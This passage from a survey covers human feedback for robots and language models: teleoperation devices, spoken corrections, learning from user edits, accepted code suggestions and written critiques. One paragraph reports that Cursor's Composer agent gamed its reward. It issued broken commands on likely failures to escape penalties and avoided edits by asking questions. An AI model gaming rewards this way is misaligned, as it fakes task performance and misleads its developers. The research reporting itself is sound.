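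Remote-control devices fail in other ways. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) explains that a SpaceMouse works rather like a set of buttons, because each direction of push moves the arm along one axis. This makes curved, flowing movements hard. However, the knob has no position that must be matched to the robot's, so a takeover can begin at once.

A leader arm is a small copy of the robot's arm that the operator moves and the robot follows. It gives more natural movements, but the robot may jerk if the two arms are in different poses when the person takes over. *RoboCopilot* (2025) describes a leader arm designed with takeovers in mind, with a game controller as its handle. The mismatch is worst with whole-body motion capture, as the ROVE operators showed. The headset system of Jiang and colleagues uses a hand-held controller and avoids jumps by copying only how the controller moves after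 the operator squeezes the trigger, regardless of where the hand started.

No device is best for every task. In *Pixel* (2026), people tidied a pillow slightly faster with a leader arm than with a virtual-reality controller (35.3 versus 39.0 seconds), but poured from a wine glass faster with the controller (29.1 versus 36.9 seconds). Overall, they preferred the controller to the leader arm, but they most liked doing the task themselves while wearing sensors, which was also much faster. This method works for collecting demonstrations but doesn't let a person take over a failing robot.

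These studies mostly measure time and preference, and few count the errors that end up in the training data. Zhou et al. (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, add that earlier comparisons almost always used tasks in which nothing moves unless the robot moves it. The results of those comparisons may not hold for catching a rolling object, where a device's delay matters more.

### Spoken corrections

Telling a robot what to do differently takes less equipment than any of these. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* They first sorted the failures of two vision-language-action models on 74 simulated instructions. In about half of the failing instructions, the robot misunderstood the task, for example by taking the wrong one of three bowls. In 22–25% it picked the wrong object, and in 5–7% it stopped after the first part of the task. It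 aimed for the right thing but misjudged how far or how hard to move in only 22–23%.

Their method corrects only misjudged movements. Someone watches a failed attempt and gives a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns this into a direction, a size and a time window, and a program adds the extra movement to the robot's own actions. After the researchers moved a real robot's base, it picked up and placed a familiar object in only 10 of 30 attempts. With one sentence of correction for each failing set-up, it succeeded in all 30. The success rate for folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30.

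The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, so sentences written by other people may work less well. On one simulated task, a fixed sentence turned 5 of 9 failures into successes, but it also caused failures in 8 of the 41 attempts that would have succeeded without it. The robot does not learn from the exchange and needs a new sentence for every new situation.

*Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns an operator's physical corrections into language commands that the robot learns from. When the operator nudges the arm with a SpaceMouse, a rule adds up the movement over five steps and, if it exceeds a millimetre in some direction, generates a command such as "move to the right". A second network trains on these commands, paired with the corrections, and learns to adjust the robot's motion on command. Together with reinforcement learning, this brought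 three bolt-handling tasks to 100% success in 101 minutes, although sequences of 12 operations succeeded only half the time.

### What demonstrations teach a language model

Language models drift for the same reason the car does. Their demonstrations contain only text that people wrote, so a model that makes a slip in the second line of a calculation is then continuing a text that no demonstrator would have produced. DAgger's remedy also applies to text, where the advice can be written comments (a later section describes how).

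Demonstrations can also teach a language model to make up facts, because the person writing the answer knows things the model doesn't, or can look them up. Suppose the prompt asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the annotator checks and writes "1931". If the model picked up that date in earlier training, the demonstration teaches it to use what it knows. If it didn't, nothing in the prompt points to 1931. The model then learns to answer similar questions with an exact year, stated confidently, and it will make one up for the next bridge. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. The problem is much milder in robotics, where the operator and the robot's cameras usually see roughly the same scene.

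If an annotator writes "I don't know" when the model could have given the correct date, the demonstration trains the model to withhold correct answers. The right demonstration depends on what the model has already learned, which the annotator can't see.

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it should have been able to answer from its earlier knowledge. Stopping training early avoided most of the increase in errors. The questions had short factual answers, so it is still unclear how large the effect is in long conversations.

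Demonstrations can also teach a model the style of a good answer without the substance. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models showed little or no improvement on tests of factual knowledge. The demonstrator was another model, but a well-informed person's demonstrations would create the same gap between style and substance.

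One remedy is to ask the model each question several times before writing the demonstration, and to demonstrate uncertainty where its answers disagree. Another is to let the model generate its own answers and reward the outcome, much as HIL-SERL does with a robot. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, the model does best to answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. It can learn which questions meet that threshold because the reward depends on its own answers rather than on somebody else's knowledge. This method requires whoever gives the reward to know the correct answers.

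## Edits to text and code

Most of what a language model writes is usable, so people tend to fix its drafts instead of starting again. They make these edits for their own purposes, so the developer pays nothing for them and the editor cares about the result. But an edited draft is still mostly the model's text, and a training method needs a way to interpret the parts the editor left unchanged.

### Three signals from one email

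Suppose an assistant drafts "Dear Dr Shah, I am writing to confirm our meeting on Tuesday at 3 pm." Its user, Tom, changes this to "Hi Priya, I am writing to confirm our meeting on Tuesday at 4 pm." Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that such an edit contains three signals:

- The edited email is a target to imitate, like a demonstration.
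- The edited email and the draft form a pair in which the edited version wins, like a preference label.
- The amount Tom changed is a cost. He replaced three words and deleted one, out of 15 in the draft, so the cost is 4/15, or about 0.27.

Each signal has its own loss. Here x is the request, y the draft, y′ the edited version and c the cost, and training minimises the average over all the edits:

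imitation: −log π(y′ | x)

preference: −log σ( λ log[ π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x) ] − λ log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] )

cost: ( f(x, y) − c )²

The preference loss is DPO, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The cost loss trains a separate network, f, to predict how much a person would change an answer. Reinforcement learning then steers the model towards answers with a low predicted cost, with the usual penalty for drifting from π₀. If Tom sends the draft unchanged, it can still be used for imitation and its cost is 0, but the preference pair contains the same text twice and so provides no training signal.

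Now suppose Tom also finds "I am writing to confirm" stuffy but doesn't bother to change it. Imitation trains the model to write the phrase, while the preference loss has little effect on it, because the phrase appears in both versions and its effects roughly cancel.

Misra and colleagues prove a theorem about this, based on how often a single edit produces the ideal answer. If it does so at least 90% of the time, a model that imitates the edits perfectly ends up at most 10% as far from the ideal as the original model was. If the chance is 20%, up to 80% of the distance can remain, and more data won't reduce it. The guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on this chance, but it requires data that cover the kinds of answers the trained model might give. Learning from the cost works best when the cost is easy to predict and some of the original drafts were already close to ideal. The results for imitation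 and DPO also assume that people edit towards better answers more often than away from them, in an exact proportion that real people may not follow.

### Thorough and partial editors

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write summaries and emails, and had a larger language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulate a user editing them. The simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages. A thorough user fixed everything that conflicted with those preferences, while a partial user fixed a random selection of the conflicts.

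For each kind of user, the researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. They then tested each trained model on 200 new requests, always with a thorough user. The table gives the average edit cost per word of draft over three runs. This cost can exceed 1 when the edited text is longer than the draft.

| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
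|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models in use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results on summaries fit the theory. Imitation nearly halved the cost when the edits came from thorough users and hardly helped when they came from partial ones. The results on emails fit less well, since DPO beat imitation with both kinds of user. On summaries edited by thorough users, DPO did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and although the researchers cut off the repetition, it may partly explain the poor result. They didn't test reinforcement learning on the cost because it was hard to implement.

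Adding the imitation and preference losses gave by far the best summaries but barely improved emails by partial users. The result depends on how much weight each loss gets, and the weighting that scores best on held-out edits may not work best in actual use.

Experiments with real translators also favour using both the imitation and preference losses. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on professional corrections of machine translations from English into German and Russian. Imitating the corrected German translations also made the faulty drafts more probable, because the two share most of their words. After imitation, the model gave the correction a higher probability than the draft for 62% of the German test sentences, up from 58%. Preference training alone raised this to 68%, and imitation followed by preference training raised it to 70%.

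As with the marked passages, preference training alone can widen the gap in likelihood between two texts while leaving both unlikely. Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the sentence it was meant to translate. On an automatic quality score out of 100, preference training raised its Russian translations from 65 to 73, while imitation raised them to 94. Imitation followed by preference training gave the best results in both languages.

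### Picking a policy while people use it

A developer often can't tell in advance whether users will be thorough or partial. Misra and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the policies from all the training methods and choosing among them during use. They call this a late ensemble. For each new request, the program picks the policy with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α × √( log(number of requests) / times this policy was used )

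The second term favours policies that the program has rarely tried, and α sets how strongly. Suppose after 100 requests policy A has an average cost of 0.30 over 90 uses and policy B has 0.40 over 10 uses. With α = 0.5, A's value is about 0.19 and B's is 0.06, so the program tries B again. If B's average cost stays higher, its value rises above A's and the program returns to A.

The late ensemble wasn't the best method in any column of the table, because it uses inferior policies for some requests, but it protects against a bad choice. In averages over the three runs, its largest gap to the best method in any column was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for adding the losses together, 0.57 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. On Misra and colleagues' own worst-case score, the late ensemble and the added losses both scored 0.16, and adding the losses needs only one model.

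### Writing the preference down

Training a separate model for every user would be expensive. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the model unchanged and have it describe in words what each user seems to want. Their method, CIPHER, handles a new request in three steps:

1. It finds the most similar past requests and merges the descriptions stored with them into one.
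2. It adds this description to the prompt and writes a draft.
3. If the user changes very little, it stores the same description with the new request. Otherwise it asks the language model what preference would explain the edits, and stores the answer.

After Tom's email, CIPHER might store the description "informal greeting, first names" and apply it the next time he writes to a colleague. Tom can read the description and correct it, which he couldn't do with a change to the model's weights.

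Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 both wrote the drafts and played the user. Compared with no learning, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, while an assistant that knew the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%. Inferring one preference for all documents, instead of matching preferences to the type of document, led to more editing of summaries than no learning did, presumably because a style that suits a film review is wrong for a news story.

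There is little evidence from real people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority chose CIPHER's summary over the strongest rival method's. When three people edited summaries to fit a preference they had been given, they changed about twice as much in CIPHER's summaries as in summaries written with the true preference.

### Hiring people to edit

Edits from ordinary use cover only what users happen to ask for and bother to fix. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe how the chip company NVIDIA paid people to produce them. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part, and those who judged science or programming answers needed a relevant degree or work experience. The procedure was:

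1. Language models wrote two answers to each prompt, mostly taken from chats that people had shared publicly.
2. Three to five annotators wrote feedback of 2 to 10 sentences on each answer. It had to open with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators could revise their feedback after seeing both answers, which discouraged harsh verdicts on minor faults. They could look up facts but not use language models.
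3. The researchers kept the three pieces of feedback whose verdicts agreed most, because they had found that outliers were usually mistaken.
4. They set aside answers that most annotators called perfectly helpful, which needed no edit, or not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite.
5. Other people edited the remaining answers to follow the feedback, and summarised their changes.
6. A language model compared each summary with the feedback, and the researchers dropped any feedback the editor seemed to have ignored.

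This produced 14,461 edited answers. Edits to programming answers added an average of 782 characters, probably as comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. In the other subjects, the average length changed by less than 100 characters.

Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened the same kinds of answers by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors were saving effort, since deleting a sentence is easier than writing one. A model trained on such edits could wrongly learn that people prefer short answers.

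A second problem appeared when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to edit answers based on feedback. About 30% of the time, the model returned the answer unchanged. They think this happens because the loss scores every token separately. If an editor keeps 95% of an answer, a model that copies the original gets nearly all the tokens right.

The researchers stopped the copying by using preference pairs. They trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both the bad edits from the early stage and unchanged answers, then used it for reinforcement learning. Scores on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which a language model grades the answers, rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error.

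### Editors stay close to the draft

When people edit a draft, their version stays closer to it than what they would have written from scratch. Machine translation researchers have studied this for years, because professional translators often correct a machine's output instead of translating the original themselves. *Post-editese* (2019) explains that the output primes the translator, so one would expect the corrected translation to keep some of its characteristics.

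In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) measured how close edits stay to the draft, using 24,220 Hindi segments from an older translation system that translators at Amazon had corrected. They compared each corrected text with the old draft and with a newer model's translation of the same original. The correction was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and closer to the newer translation in 23.7%, with the rest tied. This comparison doesn't distinguish anchoring from a sensible decision to leave good sentences alone. Distinguishing them would require translations by the same people without a draft.

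Edits go out of date when the model improves. The translations from Amazon's newer model were already better than the corrected ones in most respects, though not in following the company's style guide. Training the model to imitate the corrections raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4.

StalePO treats the old texts as examples to avoid. It lowers the probability of both the draft and the correction, pushing harder on the draft, and adds a penalty if the model's own translation becomes less probable. Another penalty limits how far the probabilities shift at each token. This raised the pass rate by 14.9 points when a language model judged the translations and by 13.8 when professional translators did. The share passing the accuracy check fell by 5.4 and 3.5 points respectively, largely because the model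 left some words untranslated. The method only makes sense for old edits, because imitating the corrected text is preferable when that text is better all round.

Anchoring also distorts tests that use edited texts as the correct answers. At Amazon, imitation scored best and StalePO worst on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference translation, because translations that resembled the old system's got higher scores.

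### Facts the model never had

Tom changed 3 pm to 4 pm because Priya had phoned him. Nothing in the assistant's input mentioned the call, so imitating this edit trains the model to change meeting times for no reason. The demonstration that gave an opening date for a little-known bridge has the same problem.

Such edits are common in medicine. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 notes that a commercial AI system drafted from doctors' conversations with patients and clinicians then edited. They estimate that in more than 45% of the notes, clinicians made at least one addition or change that the system's input didn't support. The new information can still be true, because the clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

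Because the real notes are confidential, the training experiments used hospital discharge summaries from a public dataset. Three small language models wrote drafts for 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the clinicians had written. Training the models to imitate these edits made them cover more of what clinicians consider important, but also invent more details. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

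Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 split each edit into separate changes, check each change against the patient's earlier notes, and undo those without support. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement in coverage, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did as well as the untrained model or better in nine. The filter's judgments about whether a change had support matched those of clinicians in 78% of the cases checked for one model. Filtering requires the model's full input for the draft, so developers should store it with the edit.

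### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors that suggest the next few lines collect a simpler signal. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company Cursor uses these responses as rewards to train its suggestion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

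0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to stay silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length. Policy gradients need data from the current model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects responses to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) report in *Mellum* that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also tried to suppress unhelpful suggestions from its completion model, using DPO with feedback from real-world use.

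A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training in which the editor records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who takes longer than that to consider a good suggestion therefore counts as rejecting it. An acceptance can also mislead if the programmer rewrites the suggestion a minute later.

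Checking whether the code stays in the codebase gives a better idea of its value. Cursor does this for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) reported that training on users' responses made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction by 3.13%.

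The training also exposed two faults in the reward. Cursor had been discarding any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It began asking the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

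## Written critiques

Critiques are usually easier to write than edits, but a model can't simply imitate them as it would an edited answer, because it would learn to write comments such as "you left out the ending". Most methods therefore use a language model to turn the critique into a revised answer or a set of scores, and train on those.

As in DAgger, the advice concerns the learner's own attempts.

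### Revising and imitating

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, describe a method called imitation learning from language feedback. They used it to train GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts:

1. A version of GPT-3 that follows instructions summarised a post.
2. An annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming in their own words.
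3. The same model wrote five revisions, given the post, the summary and the comment.
4. The model judged how well each revision followed the comment, and a program kept the best one.
5. The researchers fine-tuned the basic GPT-3 to write that revision when given only the post.

The last step leaves the comment out of the input, so the model learns to write the improved summary without being told what to fix.

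Annotators critiqued summaries of 5,000 posts. For each post, the same person also chose between two other summaries and wrote an ideal one, so the researchers could compare critiques with preference labels and demonstrations. Evaluators then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | How often the model's summary beat the human one |
|---|---|
| None (the instruction-following GPT-3) | 22.5% |
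| Imitating that model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| Imitating human summaries | 28.9% |
| Imitating the chosen revisions | 31.3% |
| Imitating the revisions, then using a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The human summaries were better than the revisions, yet imitating the summaries worked no better than imitating the revisions. This may be because the revisions were easier for the model to reproduce, as Scheurer and colleagues found. But the 2.4-point difference is only about one standard error, so it could be chance.

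The reward model in the last row learned from the preference labels. When it picked the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following GPT-3, its picks beat the summaries from all the models that had only been fine-tuned, including the one trained on revisions. Preference labels were therefore more useful than critiques here, though this method required generating 64 summaries for every request. Combining preference labels and critiques worked best, although the 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation.

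Many revisions also failed to do what the annotator had asked. On a separate set of posts, only 57.4% of the chosen revisions fixed the main problem, compared with 30.8% of revisions by a model that hadn't seen the comment. Much of the improvement came from asking the model to try again, since evaluators preferred the revisions made without the comment to the original summaries 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for a random revision based on the comment and 69.1% for the chosen one.

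The model was also poor at choosing among its own revisions. Its choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

In an earlier version of this work, from 2022, the researchers wrote the comments themselves and often spelled out what the summary should contain. A model trained on 100 of those comments beat the instruction-following GPT-3, but one trained on 100 comments from the annotators did not. Researchers who test a method on their own critiques may therefore overestimate how well it will work with other people's.

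### Learning to give the revision first

Imitating good revisions teaches a model nothing from bad ones. Song and colleagues use reinforcement learning to learn from both. In their experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 attempts a problem, a much larger model (Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters) criticises the attempt in up to 200 words, and Llama tries again. A program or a language model then scores the second answer. Training adjusts how likely Llama is to give that answer straight away, moving the weights in the direction

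average over revisions of [ (reward of the revision − baseline) × gradient of log π(revision | question) ]

This is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to answer as it would have answered had it already seen the feedback.

The choice of baseline affects how much the model learns. GRPO would use the average reward of the revisions in the group as the baseline. Suppose each group has eight revisions, and the critiques are so helpful that 95% of revisions succeed. In 0.95⁸ = 66% of groups, all eight succeed and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from most groups, even if its first attempts are usually wrong.

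Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline. If two of the eight first attempts are correct, the baseline is 0.25 and each successful revision has an advantage of +0.75. Once all the first attempts are correct, successful revisions have an advantage of zero, and by then the model has nothing left to learn from them. In their tests, this baseline clearly beat the usual one.

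The researchers also had to decide how to account for the revisions coming from a model that had seen the critique. An exact correction would multiply each update by the revision's probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If each token of a 500-token answer is 2% less probable without the critique, the ratio is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Such extreme ratios make training unstable. Omitting the ratio biases the updates but gave better results.

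Song and colleagues' other method trains the model to predict the critique. It adds the loss

−log π(critique | question, attempt)

to ordinary reinforcement learning. To predict what a critic will write, the model has to learn what is wrong with the attempt. It can therefore learn from failures even when it almost never succeeds. On one of the puzzles, Llama initially succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, so the reward alone gave it very little to learn from.

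The table shows how well the trained models did on their first attempt, without a critique. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which speakers always lie and which always tell the truth. In Shortest Path, it has to find a route through a grid. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and LitBench involves writing stories, which a language model scores out of 10.

| Test | Before training | Reward only | Reward, with critiques in the conversation | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
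|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The fourth column shows that a model that reads critiques during training usually learns to use them in its second attempt, but its first attempt hardly improves. Both new methods helped a great deal on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, but added only 2 to 4 percentage points on MATH500.

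To see whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence saying only that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation did worse with these sentences than with the full critiques.

The critiques sometimes contained the answer. In one Shortest Path example, Llama wrongly concluded that no route existed, and the critique listed every square on a route to the destination, which is close to a demonstration. Some of the gain may have come from a large model passing its solutions to a small one. A person who can see that an answer is wrong but doesn't know the right one couldn't help in the same way.

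### Learning to use criticism

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, took more care to keep the answer out of the critiques. They used the same model as student and teacher, but only the teacher saw the reference solution or the results of hidden tests. They told the teacher not to reveal the answer, and automatic checks flagged possible leaks in only 0.3% of cases.

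The main aim of the training was to make models better at using criticism during a conversation. The student earned a reward if it reached the right answer within a fixed number of turns. Without this training, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes ignored corrections. On one hard equation, it gave the same wrong answer three times despite precise comments from the teacher.

After training on mathematics alone, Gemini also made better use of comments in other subjects. With a teacher's help, it solved 56% of a set of linguistic puzzles, up from 42%, and 37.0% of a set of programming problems, up from 33.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics left both figures almost unchanged.

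Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. The student could then criticise its own answers, and it did better with its own criticism than with comments from a teacher who knew the solution. Song and colleagues likewise found that training a model to predict critiques made its self-criticism more useful, although the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

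### When copying a better-informed model lowers the reward

Other self-distillation methods don't need a revised answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* gives the model its own attempt along with the feedback, then compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without that feedback. Training moves the probabilities without feedback towards those with it, on the assumption that the model is better when it has the feedback.

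*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that a training step of this kind can lower the reward even when the assumption is true. In the paper's example, a model chooses between three answers. The last two columns show its probabilities after one small step under each of two losses (the step size of 0.1 is illustrative).

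| Answer | Reward | Without feedback | With feedback | After a reverse-KL step | After a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The older method minimises the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log(π / π with feedback) over the model's own answers. This penalises most heavily the answers that the model gives much more often without feedback than with it. Here that is the mediocre answer, which is nine times as likely without feedback. Its probability falls quickly, and most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, so the average reward drops even though the model does better overall with feedback.

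Agrawal and colleagues minimise a cross-entropy loss instead:

−sum over answers of [ probability with feedback × log π(answer) ]

In the example, this moves every probability a tenth of the way towards its informed value. The average reward also moves a tenth of the way, from 0.275 to 0.280.

If training continued with the same informed model, either loss would eventually bring the average reward to 0.325. But the informed model is often a copy of the network being trained and changes with it, so a step in the wrong direction may also affect later targets. Song and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it scores each revision before learning from it, but scoring requires a reward.

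The older methods also compare probabilities one token at a time and ignore how earlier choices led to later problems. If a model picks a bad approach in its first sentence, the informed model's probabilities may differ from its own on almost everything it writes after that. The update corrects the later sentences but doesn't discourage the first choice for having led to them. Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, adds these later differences to the update for each earlier token.

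DistIL generally did better than the older method. After five hours of training on science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered an average of 76.1% correctly with DistIL, 73.0% with the older method and 71.1% with the better of two versions of GRPO. On programming problems, the figures were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%.

The feedback in these experiments was correct answers, worked solutions and logs from running code. The proof assumes that the model does better on average after seeing the feedback, which may not be true of human critiques. If a critique is misleading, DistIL will move the model towards how it behaves after reading that critique.

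### Turning comments into rewards

A robot usually can't rewrite its attempt in response to a comment, but a language model can work out which parts of the attempt the comment praises or criticises. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) tested this with 26 people. Each person could see a path across a small grid and had to help an agent find it, using furniture as landmarks.

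The agent took ten steps, and the person typed a comment such as "Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Go above the clock". GPT-4o received the comment, the agent's route and the positions of the furniture, and returned a list of squares marked good or bad. A program used these marks to update its estimate of the probability that each square was on the path:

(0.5 + good marks) / (1 + good marks + bad marks)

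A square with no marks has a probability of 0.5. One good mark raises this to 0.75, and a bad mark then brings it back to 0.5. After each comment, the agent took the route with the highest total.

At first, many comments were useless to GPT-4o because they referred to things missing from its input. Some people told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, and others compared the route with an earlier attempt. The researchers therefore gave some participants a short list of instructions to describe particular steps or positions and avoid mentioning the path or previous attempts.

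| Feedback, after four rounds | Agents that followed the path exactly |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two routes | 0% |
| Comments scored only for how positive they sounded | 0% |
| Comments without the instructions | 0% |
| Comments with the instructions | 25.5% |
| The true reward for every square visited | 25.0% |

Without the instructions, comments worked no better than preference labels. With them, a single comment cut the agent's errors by 42%, more than the true reward did at that stage. The true reward covers only squares the agent has visited, whereas a person can name a good square it hasn't tried.

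The comparison with preference labels favors comments because it counts rounds of feedback rather than the time they took. Comments averaged about 17 words, and someone could probably make several choices between two routes in the time it takes to type a comment.

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches each phrase of a critique to the words it refers to in a language model's answer. It trains a reward model to score passages and explain its scores, then applies each score to the words in that passage. This method did better than a single reward per answer on summarising, programming and question answering.

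Song and colleagues object that converting text to numbers throws away much of its meaning. If an answer claims that water boils at 100 °C on Everest, a person might write "the temperature is wrong, it's about 70 °C at that height". A low score on "100 °C" trains the model to avoid that number but doesn't supply the right one. A revision can keep the correction, and so can the grid method, which turns suggestions into high scores.

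### Errors in critiques

A critique can miss a fault, invent one, or describe a real one too vaguely to help. The effect depends on the training method.

Critics leave out many faults because nobody asks them for a complete list. Scheurer and colleagues asked for only the most important shortcoming of each summary. A revision that fixes that shortcoming may keep all the others, and a model trained to imitate the revision then learns to reproduce them. In the grid experiment, two people commenting on the same task rarely mentioned the same things. Only 10% of the marks that came from either person's comments came from both. The instructions raised this to 22%. As with marked passages, a learner shouldn't treat what a critic leaves out as approved.

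Critiques that invent faults are more dangerous for methods that never check the revised answer. Suppose a model correctly writes that water boils at about 70 °C on Everest, and a critic tells it to change this to 100 °C. Scheurer and colleagues' method would favour the revision that follows this advice most closely, and so train the model to give the false answer. Song and colleagues' self-distillation would make the false answer less likely if the reward was accurate, but their critique-prediction method would still train the model to find fault with correct answers.

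Invented faults also make up a growing share of critiques as a model improves. Suppose a critic finds 60% of real faults and wrongly objects to 20% of good answers. If 40 of 100 answers are faulty, 24 objections are right and 12 are wrong. If a better model gives 10 faulty answers in 100, 6 objections are right and 18 are wrong. The share of objections that are wrong rises from a third to three quarters, even though the critic's error rates haven't changed.

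One remedy is to compare critiques from several people, as the HelpSteer3 team did. This helps less when several critics share the same misconception.

A language model may misinterpret vague comments. Even with the instructions, only 70.6% of the marks in the grid experiment were correct. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave the same comments to five language models, 84% of the marks that all five produced were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one produced. A program could therefore discard marks on which the models disagree, or ask the person what they meant.

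Confident wording may make these errors harder to catch, as it did in Hosking and colleagues' study of assertive answers, and it might also mislead the model. Klissarov and colleagues warn that training a model to accept correction could make it sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user. In their training, the teacher commented only when the student's answer was wrong, so the student never had to defend a correct answer against mistaken criticism. A useful test would be to criticise the model's correct answers and count how often it changes them.

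### AI help for critics

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, including flaws that other people had inserted deliberately.

OpenAI applied the same idea to code with CriticGPT, which Nat McAleese and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had just found it. Because the researchers knew where these bugs were, they could check whether a critique had caught them. Contractors also compared critiques, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model and then CriticGPT.

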